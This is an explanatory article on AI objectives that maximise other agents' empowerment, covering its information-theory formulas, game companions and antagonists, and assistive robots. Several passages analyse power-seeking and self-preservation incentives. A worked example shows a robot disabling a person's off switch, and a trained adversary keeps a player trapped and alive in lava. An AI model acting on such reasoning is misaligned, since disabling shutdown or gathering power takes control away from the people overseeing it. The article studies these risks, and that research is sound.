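# Artificial intelligence that maximises other agents' options: stability, empowerment and domination

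## What it means to maximise another agent's options

Most designs for a helpful artificial intelligence (AI) have the machine pursue a person's goals, which it is either told or infers. A smaller line of research instead gives the machine the single aim of increasing what other agents, usually humans, are able to do. Researchers call such an assistant goal-agnostic because it helps without knowing or inferring what the person wants.

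A household robot might look after a woman who uses a wheelchair. A box blocks the kitchen doorway and the garden door is locked. The robot doesn't know whether she wants to make tea or sit outside, so it moves the box and unlocks the door. Even if she then does neither, the robot has met its goal, which was to give her more options.

The main rival design is the assistance game, in which the machine treats the person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) as unknown and learns it by interacting with her. As *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out, this requires that a true utility function exists and that the machine can identify it. The robot that clears doorways needs neither assumption. It is much less obvious whether its objective would stay stable once the robot became very good at its job, and whether the robot would protect people from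 domination by machines or help to bring that about. Answering either question requires an exact statement of the objective.

### An ethical imperative and a formula

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. He closed a lecture on the nervous system, *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), with what he called the ethical imperative, "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He argued that every organism regulates itself and is therefore responsible for its own acts. A person who grants that other self-regulating beings exist can no longer place himself at the centre of reality, and only the relation between him and them remains real.

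Von Foerster did not specify whose choices he meant. The Open University's systems-thinking course *Managing complexity* takes him to mean that one should not limit what other people can do. *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2020) reports that he later told an interviewer he should have addressed the imperative to himself, by name. That fits the distinction he drew in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), where moral codes take the form "Thou shalt" and ethics the form "I shall". By that distinction, an engineer who writes the imperative into a machine turns it back into a moral code.

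Dodig-Crnkovic also objected that a larger number of choices is no guide until people have settled, in dialogue, which choices are good. This is the objection that matters most for any formula. Von Foerster seems to have shared some of this concern. In *Invitation to Recursioning*, Pangaro recalls that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggests a heap of arbitrary variants.

The formula has a separate origin. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, were looking for a utility function that would suit any organism or robot, whatever its task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they noted that very different creatures seem to pursue the same sort of thing. Money lets a person do more, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available.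 They summed up the common rule as "keep your options open" and proposed a measure of it, called empowerment. Other researchers later proposed "future state maximization" as a computational reading of von Foerster's imperative, and *The relationship of future state maximization and von foerster's ethical imperative* (2020) used results on empowerment to contradict some of their claims.

### Options measured in bits

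Picture a person with a row of buttons and an observer who sees only what happens after each press. Mutual information is the amount that the outcome tells the observer, on average, about which button the person pressed. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If all the buttons do the same thing, the observer learns nothing and the mutual information is zero. With $A$ for the action and $S$ for the state that follows,

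$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often the person presses button $a$, $p(s\mid a)$ is the chance that this button leads to outcome $s$, and $p(s)$ is the overall chance of that outcome.

The result depends on the person's habits. Someone who always presses the same button conveys nothing, however good the buttons are. Channel capacity takes the habits out, by asking for the pattern of pressing that would convey the most:

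$$C=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Engineers use this quantity to state how much a noisy telephone line can carry. Klyubin and his colleagues treated an agent's body and surroundings as a line of the same kind, running from its actions to what it later senses, and called the capacity of that line *empowerment*. For $n$-step empowerment the agent fixes a sequence of $n$ actions in advance, and only the state after the last of them counts:

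$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

Where every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless square grid that can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. There are 25 possible sequences of two moves, but many end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 cells and its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. If the agent is in the corner of a walled room, two of its moves run into a wall and leave it where it was. It can then reach only three cells in one step, and its one-step empowerment drops to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

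Counting outcomes no longer works when results are uncertain. Suppose a switch has two positions, one for light and one for dark, and faulty wiring reverses the result 10 per cent of the time. With sound wiring, the capacity would be 1 bit. The fault leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about the result of each action, so the capacity is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. The switch works correctly nine times out of ten, but the fault removes nearly half of the measured influence over the lamp. If the wiring reversed the result half the time, the capacity would be zero.

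If the switch reversed the result every time, capacity would return to a full bit, because a perfectly reversed switch transmits as much as a correct one. But a person who did not know about the reversal would get the wrong light every time. Capacity measures the options of someone who already knows what each action does, and much human powerlessness consists of not knowing this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists this gap, which it calls bounded rationality, among the things that capacity leaves out. Another is whether people attain their goals, which some newer measures count directly.

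An agent's measured empowerment also depends on what the designer counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid and computed five-step empowerment for two agents that could push it equally well. The agent that could sense only its own position scored 5.93 bits everywhere. The agent that could also sense the box scored up to 7.79 bits near it, because two routes to the same cell might leave the box in different places. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which the sensor also records every past action. Every sequence of actions then counts as a separate outcome, so empowerment is at its maximum wherever the agent stands. A machine rewarded for increasing a person's empowerment could therefore raise its score simply by showing her a log of her own keystrokes.

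The other decision is how far ahead to look. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment depends only on the nearest walls, while ten-step empowerment roughly tracks how central a cell is. With a horizon of 100 steps, every cell can be reached from every other, so empowerment is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues named this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world. An assistant with a horizon that long would have no reason to move any boxes.

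### What a person could do and what she does

Empowerment measures potential influence because its formula takes a maximum over the agent's possible patterns of actions. The pattern that achieves the maximum need not resemble anything the agent does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes it as a device for scoring a state, not a model of human behaviour.

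*Effective empowerment* is the information that an agent's actions carry into its future states under the policy it actually follows, rather than the maximum they could carry. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. In the corner of the room, where the capacity is 1.58 bits, an agent that picks its five moves equally often stays put three times in five, and its actions carry 1.37 bits. If it never moves, its actions carry none. In the open, where the capacity is 2.32 bits, the actions of an agent that stays put nine times out of ten and otherwise steps north carry 0.47 bits.

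Researchers turned to the effective version largely because it is easier to estimate. It requires a model of what the person does, but not a search over everything she might do. For that reason, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adopts it for language models. But someone who knows what she wants and goes straight to it is perfectly predictable, so her actions carry no information, and by this measure she has no effective empowerment even while she is getting what she wants. An assistant that can influence her habits could therefore raise her measured empowerment by making her behaviour more erratic.

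### Another agent inside the formula

Klyubin and his colleagues had in mind an agent that raises its own empowerment. Such an agent avoids traps, dead ends and destruction. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and describe the aversion to death as a natural result of maximising empowerment. For an assistant that maximises a human's empowerment, its own survival matters only as a means to that end.

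*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* writes the human's empowerment in state $s$ as $\mathfrak{E}_h(s\mid\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy, so the measure does depend on the robot's own behaviour. That behaviour is part of the channel between the human's actions and what happens next. If the robot stands in the cell north of a person on the open grid, she can reach four cells instead of five, and her empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2.00. It returns to 2.32 when the robot steps aside. In the unreliable lamp example, the formula gives 0.53 bits whether the reversals come from a loose wire or from an assistant that overrides her at random one time in ten.

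Because the robot reacts to the human, it also matters whether she can react to the robot. In the original *open-loop* definition, she commits to a sequence of actions beforehand. The *closed-loop* version in the same 2026 paper lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Salge and colleagues noted that most work had used the open-loop form because it is far simpler to compute, and they expected little difference between the two in most situations. That is doubtful for an assistant, because a person who can watch the robot and change course has influence that she would lack with a fixed plan.

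A third party complicates the goal further, because each agent's channel in a shared environment depends on how the others behave. Salge and colleagues report situations in which one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents. "Maximise human empowerment" is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone specifies which humans and how to weigh them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the danger with a bystander, a person whom the assistant is not there to help. Once the assistant has learned its task, the bystander's actions, which previously led to different futures, all lead to the same one.

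### Making the number computable

Capacity takes a lot of computation to calculate, for two reasons. With five possible moves there are $5^n$ sequences of length $n$, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost ten million for ten. The best distribution over those sequences also has no simple expression when results are uncertain, so a computer has to search for it separately for each state it scores.

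The standard search is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972. It starts with all actions equally likely and scores each one by how much its results differ from the average result. It then makes distinctive actions more likely and redundant ones less likely, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the corner of the room, staying and the two blocked moves share one outcome, which starts with a probability of 3/5. The algorithm multiplies the weights of those three actions by 5/3 and the weights of the two real moves by 5. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, each of the three reachable cells has a probability of 1/3. The estimate rises from 1.37 bits to the correct 1.58 in a single pass, although the algorithm needs many passes in noisy worlds.

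For a robot with continuous joints and camera images, the method is impractical without approximation, because the sums become integrals over every possible next state. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced the usual random sampling with neural networks that describe each next state as a bell curve, for which the comparison in the formula has an exact solution. They tested this on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. The computed empowerment was highest when the pendulum was balanced upright, where a small push can send it anywhere. They proposed using empowerment as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

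Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), took another route. They trained a second network, $q$, to guess from the outcome which action the agent had taken. The quality of the guesses sets a floor under the mutual information:

$$I(A;S)\;\ge\; H(A)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s)\big]$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the actions, which measures how unpredictable they are before anyone sees the outcome. If the network always predicts correctly, the last term is zero and the bound equals the true value; poor predictions make the estimate too low. This variational bound needs no list of all the action sequences and no explicit model of the world, and it let agents estimate empowerment from images. More recent work has gone back to exact solutions of simplified problems. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence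 of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the world as approximately linear around its current course, adds sensor noise, and uses a procedure called water-filling, which allocates a limited amount of effort to the directions in which actions change the future most.

All these shortcuts affect safety because a trained assistant pursues the estimate it receives as reward. If it optimises hard enough, it will find cases where the estimate differs from the person's real influence, and there are many such cases when the estimate comes from a bell curve or a guessing network.

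### Control, and power as a means

Empowerment measures an agent's control over what it will later sense. Its inventors, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, saw it as a form of control, though people who favour this approach sometimes present it as the opposite. The second of their 2005 papers, *Empowerment*, has the subtitle "A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control", and they gave "the striving for domination and control" among animals as one of their inspirations. A designer can use the same formula to build an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment, and so tries to give her control over her surroundings, or one that maximises its own, and so tries to gain control over its surroundings, including her. The moral difference lies in whose actions the designer puts into the formula, and whom or what those actions affect.

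Even a machine designed to maximise the right person's options may have reason to gather power for itself. Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues gave the general argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A reward function assigns a score to each state. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch ends in shutdown and the right branch leads to a room with three different states in which it could settle. If we assign rewards to the four end states at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so a patient agent does best by going right, away from shutdown, in three cases out of four. They proved more generally that if one branch contains a relabelled copy of the other branch's options, plus some extra ones,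 at least as many reward functions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

The theorem is about optimal behaviour, counted over reward functions, but trained systems are seldom optimal and nobody picks a reward function at random. "Widen people's options" is one particular objective, so we cannot infer from the theorem how a machine with that objective would behave. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies, though, because a robot cannot clear doorways if someone has switched it off, and it can clear more of them if it has more tools and access.

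The corner example shows how the reasons can conflict. A woman in the corner has three outcomes available, and a robot could give her five by knocking down the walls. She also has a switch that turns the robot off for good, which counts as another outcome. If the robot leaves the switch alone and finishes the work, she has six outcomes, or 2.58 bits. If she switches it off before it starts, she keeps three, or 1.58 bits. If the robot disables the switch first, she is certain of five, or 2.32 bits. A robot that maximises her expected long-run empowerment will therefore leave the switch alone only if it puts the chance of her pressing it below about 26 per cent. In this model the switch is worth 0.26 bits, and the robot will give it up for anything worth more, though the model is crude and a designer could give the switch extra weight.

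### Stability and domination

"Stable" can mean several things here, and an objective may be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

An objective is *stable under optimisation* if it still produces what its designers intended when a capable system pursues it hard. The keystroke log fails this test because the measured value rises although the person can do nothing new. Most of the formula's weaknesses, from the choice of sensor to the reversed lamp switch, are also problems of stability.

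An agent is *stable under correction* if it keeps serving people's options when they want to change, pause or replace it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets its principal (the person or group it acts for) do these things and helps them. The robot in the corner fails this test once it expects the woman to reach for the switch.

A *stable balance of power* requires that the agent not become so powerful that people's options depend on its goodwill. People can become dependent in this way without any conflict. If the robot clears all the doorways in a town, everyone's empowerment may be high but depend entirely on the robot continuing to behave as it does. The formula takes the robot's policy as given, so this dependence does not lower anyone's score.

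Agents of this kind are *stable under competition* if they are not displaced by rivals that seek power for themselves or merely please their users. This depends on which systems companies build and customers choose, not on the formula, so a well-designed empowering assistant could still lose to one that flatters.

Domination is distinct from all of these. It means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. Suppose an assistant could reverse the lamp switch at any time and nobody could stop it. If it never did so, the person would keep her full bit of empowerment, but the assistant would still dominate her.

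## Game companions and opponents built from one formula

Characters in a simple video game were among the first systems in which one agent acted on another's empowerment. Designers usually write a script for a companion, a computer-controlled character that fights alongside the player, and the script fails in situations they did not foresee. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) replaced the script with a general rule called coupled empowerment maximisation. The companion acts to raise a weighted sum of the player's empowerment, its own, and its influence on the player.

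The rule is meant to cover three duties that a companion has in almost any game: keeping the player able to play, helping her without getting in the way, and staying in working order so that it can help later. The companion is goal-agnostic, and the rule relies on the assumption that a player with more options will find it easier to reach her goal, whatever it is.

### A companion with three weights

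On each turn the companion picks the action $a$ with the highest total:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{P}\mid a]+\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{C}\mid a]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{T}\mid a]\Big)$$

$\mathfrak{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathfrak{E}^C$ is the companion's own. $\mathfrak{E}^T$ is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player senses. Including this term keeps the companion close enough to affect the player, which it must do to help her. The designer sets the three weights, written $\alpha$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the player's possible moves, since the companion cannot know in advance which one she will make.

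To choose an action, the companion predicts how the enemies will respond to each option and what the player might do next. It then computes the three capacities in the resulting situations and adds them up, giving each a weight. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton settled by experiment on weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer, with the companion looking two actions ahead.

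In the test game, the player had to cross a dungeon of rooms and corridors while enemies shot at her. When an enemy was about to kill her, the companion killed it first at any positive weight on the player's empowerment, because a dead player has none. The companion also stood diagonally to her rather than directly beside her, where it would have blocked a move. Corridors were a harder test because a character in one can move in only two directions. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of the first room, but the transfer term was enough to make it follow her through the corridor.

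In the most striking scenario, enemies threatened the player and her companion at the same time. If the player could survive a wound, the companion dodged first and let her be hit, then killed her attacker and finally its own. If she had only one health point left, it sacrificed itself to save her.

The first version also had two faults. In many games a character with one health point moves and shoots as well as a character with ten, so an injury removed no options within the companion's two-step lookahead. Christoph Salge said in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), that shooting the player made no difference to the total, so the companion sometimes shot her. In the terms of the previous section, the objective was not stable under optimisation. The researchers fixed this by changing the companion's model of the game so that a character's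 actions became more likely to fail as its health fell.

The other fault came from assuming that the player acts at random. A random player might shoot her companion, so the companion stayed out of her line of fire. Salge called it "very afraid of you". The researchers added a trust assumption, under which the companion ignores any move by the player that would probably destroy it. The companion then stayed close, but only because it no longer expected her to shoot it. This did not improve its stability under correction, because the change gave it no reason to let her stop it.

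### The same formula with a minus sign

The formula also allows the weight on the player to be negative. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, another 2016 paper by Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, gave the general rule with a plus-or-minus sign in front of every other agent's empowerment, plus for support and minus for antagonism. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius built the antagonist later, in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), with weights of −0.5 on the player's empowerment, 0.5 on the adversary's own and 0.1 on transfer.

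The researchers put the two characters on a platform surrounded by lava, which reduces a character's health on every turn it stands in it. An adversary that could only walk moved up to the player and blocked her way. When they gave it the ability to push, it pushed her into the lava and then blocked every route back to the platform.

They then gave it the ability to heal her. The adversary still pushed her into the lava, but when she was about to die it healed her, keeping her alive with too little health to climb out. The formula rewards the adversary for its own empowerment, and it has more influence over its surroundings while there is a living player to act on. The formula also rewards it for reducing the player's empowerment, and a player trapped in lava has almost none. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let her die. Keeping her alive in the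 lava is a plain case of domination, since she survives each turn only because the adversary chooses to heal her, and she has no way to constrain that choice.

Other weights produced characters that behaved differently. With the default settings and a ranged weapon, the adversary stayed in its own half of an arena and shot the player only if she entered it. Doubling the negative weight on her empowerment and cutting the weight on the adversary's own to 0.1 or less made it chase her. In another level, it stepped on floor triggers in a separate room to fire turrets at her as she passed.

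Most of what made the companion helpful also made the adversary dangerous. The transfer term kept the companion close enough to the player to help and the adversary close enough to do harm. The health adjustment stopped the companion from treating injuries as harmless, but it also made injuring the player worthwhile for the adversary. A calculation that finds which square to leave free so that someone can pass also finds which square to block. A system's skill at widening people's options is therefore no evidence that it is safe, and its safety depends heavily on who can change the sign in the formula.

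The researchers changed the other two weights along with the sign, so the two games are not a controlled comparison. In both papers they described scenarios they had designed and did not measure results with human players. The point about the sign still follows from the formula itself. CORDIS's *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a European Union summary of Salge's project, adds that antagonistic behaviour of this kind would be dangerous in real robots.

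### Three terms in place of Asimov's three laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey humans unless this breaks the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed replacing these laws with three measurements. It argued that no robot can apply rules whose meaning depends on words like "harm", which human lawyers still disagree about.

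The human's empowerment replaces Asimov's First Law. In the simulation, a laser barrier stops a person but does not affect the robot. When she is near the barrier, her empowerment is highest if the robot blocks the beam so she can pass. When she is far away, the robot gains nothing by blocking it. Salge told Quanta Magazine that he preferred this to safety alone, because Asimov's robots could keep people safe by shutting them in containers, whereas empowerment gives the robot a reason to keep extending what people can do.

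Salge and Polani replaced the Second Law with transfer empowerment, but reversed the direction used in the game companion. The companion maximised its own influence on the player, while they wanted the robot to maximise the human's influence on what the robot senses. Control over a shared variable is limited, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, and a robot using the companion's version has a reason to take control away from the person.

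In one simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see her, which gave her a lot of influence over where it went. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to direct such a robot by gesture. This is a weak kind of obedience, however, because the measure rewards any reliable response. A robot that always did the opposite of what she signalled would score just as well.

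The robot's own empowerment replaces the Third Law, since a broken robot has none. This term conflicts directly with the second, which measures a person's influence over the robot. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down when a person comes within a fixed distance. The person's influence was highest around that distance, because a step either way could stop the robot or leave it running. The robot's own empowerment began to fall at the same distance, so this term drives the robot away from the place where the second term draws it. Salge and Polani expected a robot that maximised only its own empowerment to drift away from people over time, particularly from people it could not predict.

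They did not claim that the three terms are a complete ethics for robots, and they acknowledged practical limits. A robot with a short planning horizon can stop a bullet, but it cannot recognise that a restriction such as an environmental law benefits people in the long run. The robot must also identify the humans around it and model what they can do and sense. The designer's choice of sensors determines which human abilities it protects. The calculations used only the open-loop form of empowerment.

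### How much the robot's own power should count

A robot should arguably maximise its own empowerment as well, because it has to survive in order to help. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) reported that agents maximising their own empowerment kept themselves alive under threat. It is difficult to decide how much weight the robot's own empowerment should get.

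Asimov used a strict ranking, in which the human always comes first. Salge and Polani objected that a robot can nearly always find some tiny gain in the human's empowerment, so it would never consider the other terms. They imagined a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Under a strict ranking, the robot could not scratch the person, even though people would lose far more without the robots. A weighted sum avoids this problem, but they knew of no principled way to choose the weights.

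The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a woman and a robot share a building with one lift. The robot can leave the lift to her, keep it for itself, or stand guard and hold her door shut. Assume its influence on her is the same in all three cases, so the transfer term makes no difference. The last three columns give the weighted totals, with her weight listed before the robot's. The highest total in each column is in bold.

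| Robot's action | Her options | Robot's options | Companion (0.5, 0.2) | More weight on itself (0.5, 0.5) | Adversary (−0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her the lift | 16 places, 4 bits | 4 places, 2 bits | **2.4** | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Keep the lift | 4 places, 2 bits | 32 places, 5 bits | 2.0 | **3.5** | 1.5 |
| Hold her door shut | 1 place, 0 bits | 16 places, 4 bits | 0.8 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

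With the companion's weights, the robot leaves her the lift. Once the weight on its own empowerment passes one third, it takes the lift and she loses three quarters of the places she could reach, even though the formula still gives her empowerment a positive weight. Salge told Quanta Magazine that his team had made the companion care "a bit more" about the player's empowerment than about its own. In this building, that would not be enough to leave her the lift, because a robot with a weight of 0.5 on her empowerment and 0.4 on its own still takes it.

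Holding the door shut slightly reduces the robot's own empowerment, so only the adversary does it. The adversary's formula has a minus sign on the other agent's empowerment, so it will give up some of its own to take away things it has no use for. A robot that gives its own power too much weight instead takes whatever it can use.

A safe weight can also become unsafe as the robot improves. If a more capable robot could use the lift to reach 4,096 places, or 12 bits, then with the original companion weights, keeping the lift would score 3.4 and leaving it to her would score 2.4, so she would lose it. A fixed weight will not maintain a stable balance of power unless the robot's ability to help her grows along with its ability to help itself.

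A later paper, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compares "egoistic" agents, which maximise their own empowerment, with "altruistic" ones, which maximise another's. Two egoistic agents joined by a tendon cooperated if their strengths were similar, but formed a dominance hierarchy if one was much stronger. This was a simple mechanical system, but a person and a highly capable machine would be more like the unequal pair.

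In 2017 Salge said the main obstacle to using the method on real robots was the amount of computation needed to calculate empowerment far ahead in a rich environment. That obstacle is now smaller, at least for an agent's own empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the number of distinct skills an agent can carry out from a given state, and trains the agent to seek out states where the number is high. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without any reward for doing so. The game included no person whose options they could have reduced. But the self-regarding term would also encourage a capable assistant to gather resources and build defences, and giving that term more weight would encourage this more.

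Salge and Polani also suggested avoiding the choice of weights by having the robot maximise only the human's empowerment, over a long enough horizon. They conjectured that the robot would still look after itself and respond to her, because she would have fewer options later without a working robot. In the building, such a robot would leave her the lift. The horizon would have to be chosen carefully, since in the maze described earlier a very long one made every position look equally good. If the conjecture is right, the robot would also have a reason to protect itself even with its own empowerment left out of the sum, and that reason would grow stronger the more useful it expected to be.

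## Robots that help without guessing the goal

The game companion of 2016 had to balance the player's power against its own. From 2020 onwards, researchers who applied the idea to robots left out the terms for the machine's own power. They trained assistants to widen another agent's options, measured how often that agent then succeeded, and compared the results with those of the usual approach, in which the machine first works out what the person wants.

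### How goal inference goes wrong

Much of this research concerns shared autonomy, in which a robot combines a person's commands with actions of its own. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a common design. The software keeps a probability for each thing the user might be trying to do, and takes the actions that best advance the likely goal. Whenever she acts, it can update those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

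$$P(g\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid g)\,P(g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before she takes action $a$, and $P(a\mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal would take that action.

Suppose the woman in the wheelchair is heading for the garden, but the robot's list contains only the kitchen and the bathroom. The kitchen lies in roughly the same direction as the garden, so the robot gives each of her moves a probability of 0.6 if she wants the kitchen and 0.2 if she wants the bathroom. It starts at even odds. After one move it puts the kitchen at 75 per cent, after two at 90 and after three at 96. More evidence makes it surer of the wrong goal because its probabilities must sum to one over the goals on the list. Listing every conceivable goal avoids this, but the robot may then have to act while its belief is still divided among dozens of them.

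Even when the list is right, the evidence can be ambiguous. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), 15 people steered a robot arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, in nearly the same direction from the starting point. Early in the movement, a user's commands fit both boxes about equally well, so applying Bayes' rule barely changes the robot's estimate of which box the user wants. People also change their minds. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a test in which users kept switching between items on a desk, and it reports that the robot's predictions fluctuate in such cases, which makes steady assistance difficult.

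Even a robot that correctly guesses a person's goal must still choose how to help. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person in a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path for her, or it could carry her to the other end, which would make her passive. Some evidence suggests that people feel the difference. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that 24 participants who grasped objects with a robot arm had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, when the robot had more goal-directed autonomy.

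### Assistance via empowerment

Du and colleagues illustrated AvE ("assistance via empowerment") with a robot that operates four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. A robot that infers goals picks B by mistake. A robot that estimates her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

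They trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, with a bonus added to its ordinary reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

$s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general parts of the job, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the human's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight the designer gives that estimate.

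True empowerment takes too long to compute for a machine that has to learn while a person is using it, so Du and colleagues devised a faster proxy. The computer simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and calculates the variance of their end points, which measures how widely they spread. An earlier method counted the different end states, but this is of little use when positions are continuous, because no two end points are exactly alike. On a simulated pendulum, the proxy was highest at the upright position, as true empowerment is.

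Spread is a poor measure of options. If a person can reach only two places, 10 metres to her left and 10 metres to her right, and each is equally likely, the variance of her position is 100. If she can also stop at every whole metre in between, and all the places are equally likely, she has 21 options instead of 2, but the variance falls to about 37. A machine that optimised variance hard enough could therefore raise it by blocking the places in between. Random gusts that pushed her around would also raise the variance, although she would have less control. Du and colleagues acknowledged that their stand-in assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

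Du and colleagues first tested their assistant on a grid. A simulated person moved greedily towards a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for her to move trapped her in a corner or in the centre. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could shift a block to any adjacent free cell. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals, counted a trial as a failure if she had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and averaged the number of steps over the successful trials.

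| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the spread of end points | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
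| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

When the list of possible goals was short and correct, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and quicker. Otherwise it failed in up to half the trials. In these failures, the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The simulated person then stopped in the next cell and waited, which gave the assistant no more evidence, and neither did anything useful until time ran out. An assistant that maximises empowerment would have moved the block because it was in her way, so Du and colleagues suggested a hybrid that switches to empowerment when inference gets stuck.

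The size of the gap depends on how the simulated person behaves. A real person would probably point or shout, and the robot could learn from that. But the test isolates the main advantage of goal-agnostic help, which is that an assistant with no list of goals cannot be misled by a bad list.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

In the second test, real people played the video game Lunar Lander, using a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags' position changes from game to game. Most people find the game extremely difficult. Du and colleagues added a copilot with the same six controls. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the flags' position.

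Two versions of the copilot received the game's reward for landing at the right place. One of them, the empowering copilot, also received the spread bonus, calculated from ten random trajectories at each state. The empowering copilot was therefore only partly goal-agnostic, because it was trained to land even though it did not know where the player wanted to land.

Before recruiting people, the researchers used simulated pilots with built-in faults. Without a copilot, a pilot that chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed in 11.6 per cent of games. The ordinary copilot reduced this to 8.5 per cent, and the empowering one raised it to 30.7. A pilot that never used the main thruster landed in 2.8 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 10.8 per cent with the empowering one. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the choice of copilot made almost no difference (38.4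 per cent with the ordinary one and 37.3 with the empowering one).

Twenty people, aged 21 to 49, then took part in the user study. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order to cancel out the effect of practice. The copilots had already trained with a simulated pilot and kept learning from each participant. On average, participants succeeded in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The empowering copilot slowed the craft and kept it steady, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The ordinary one sometimes took over and swung the craft away from where the player was trying to go.

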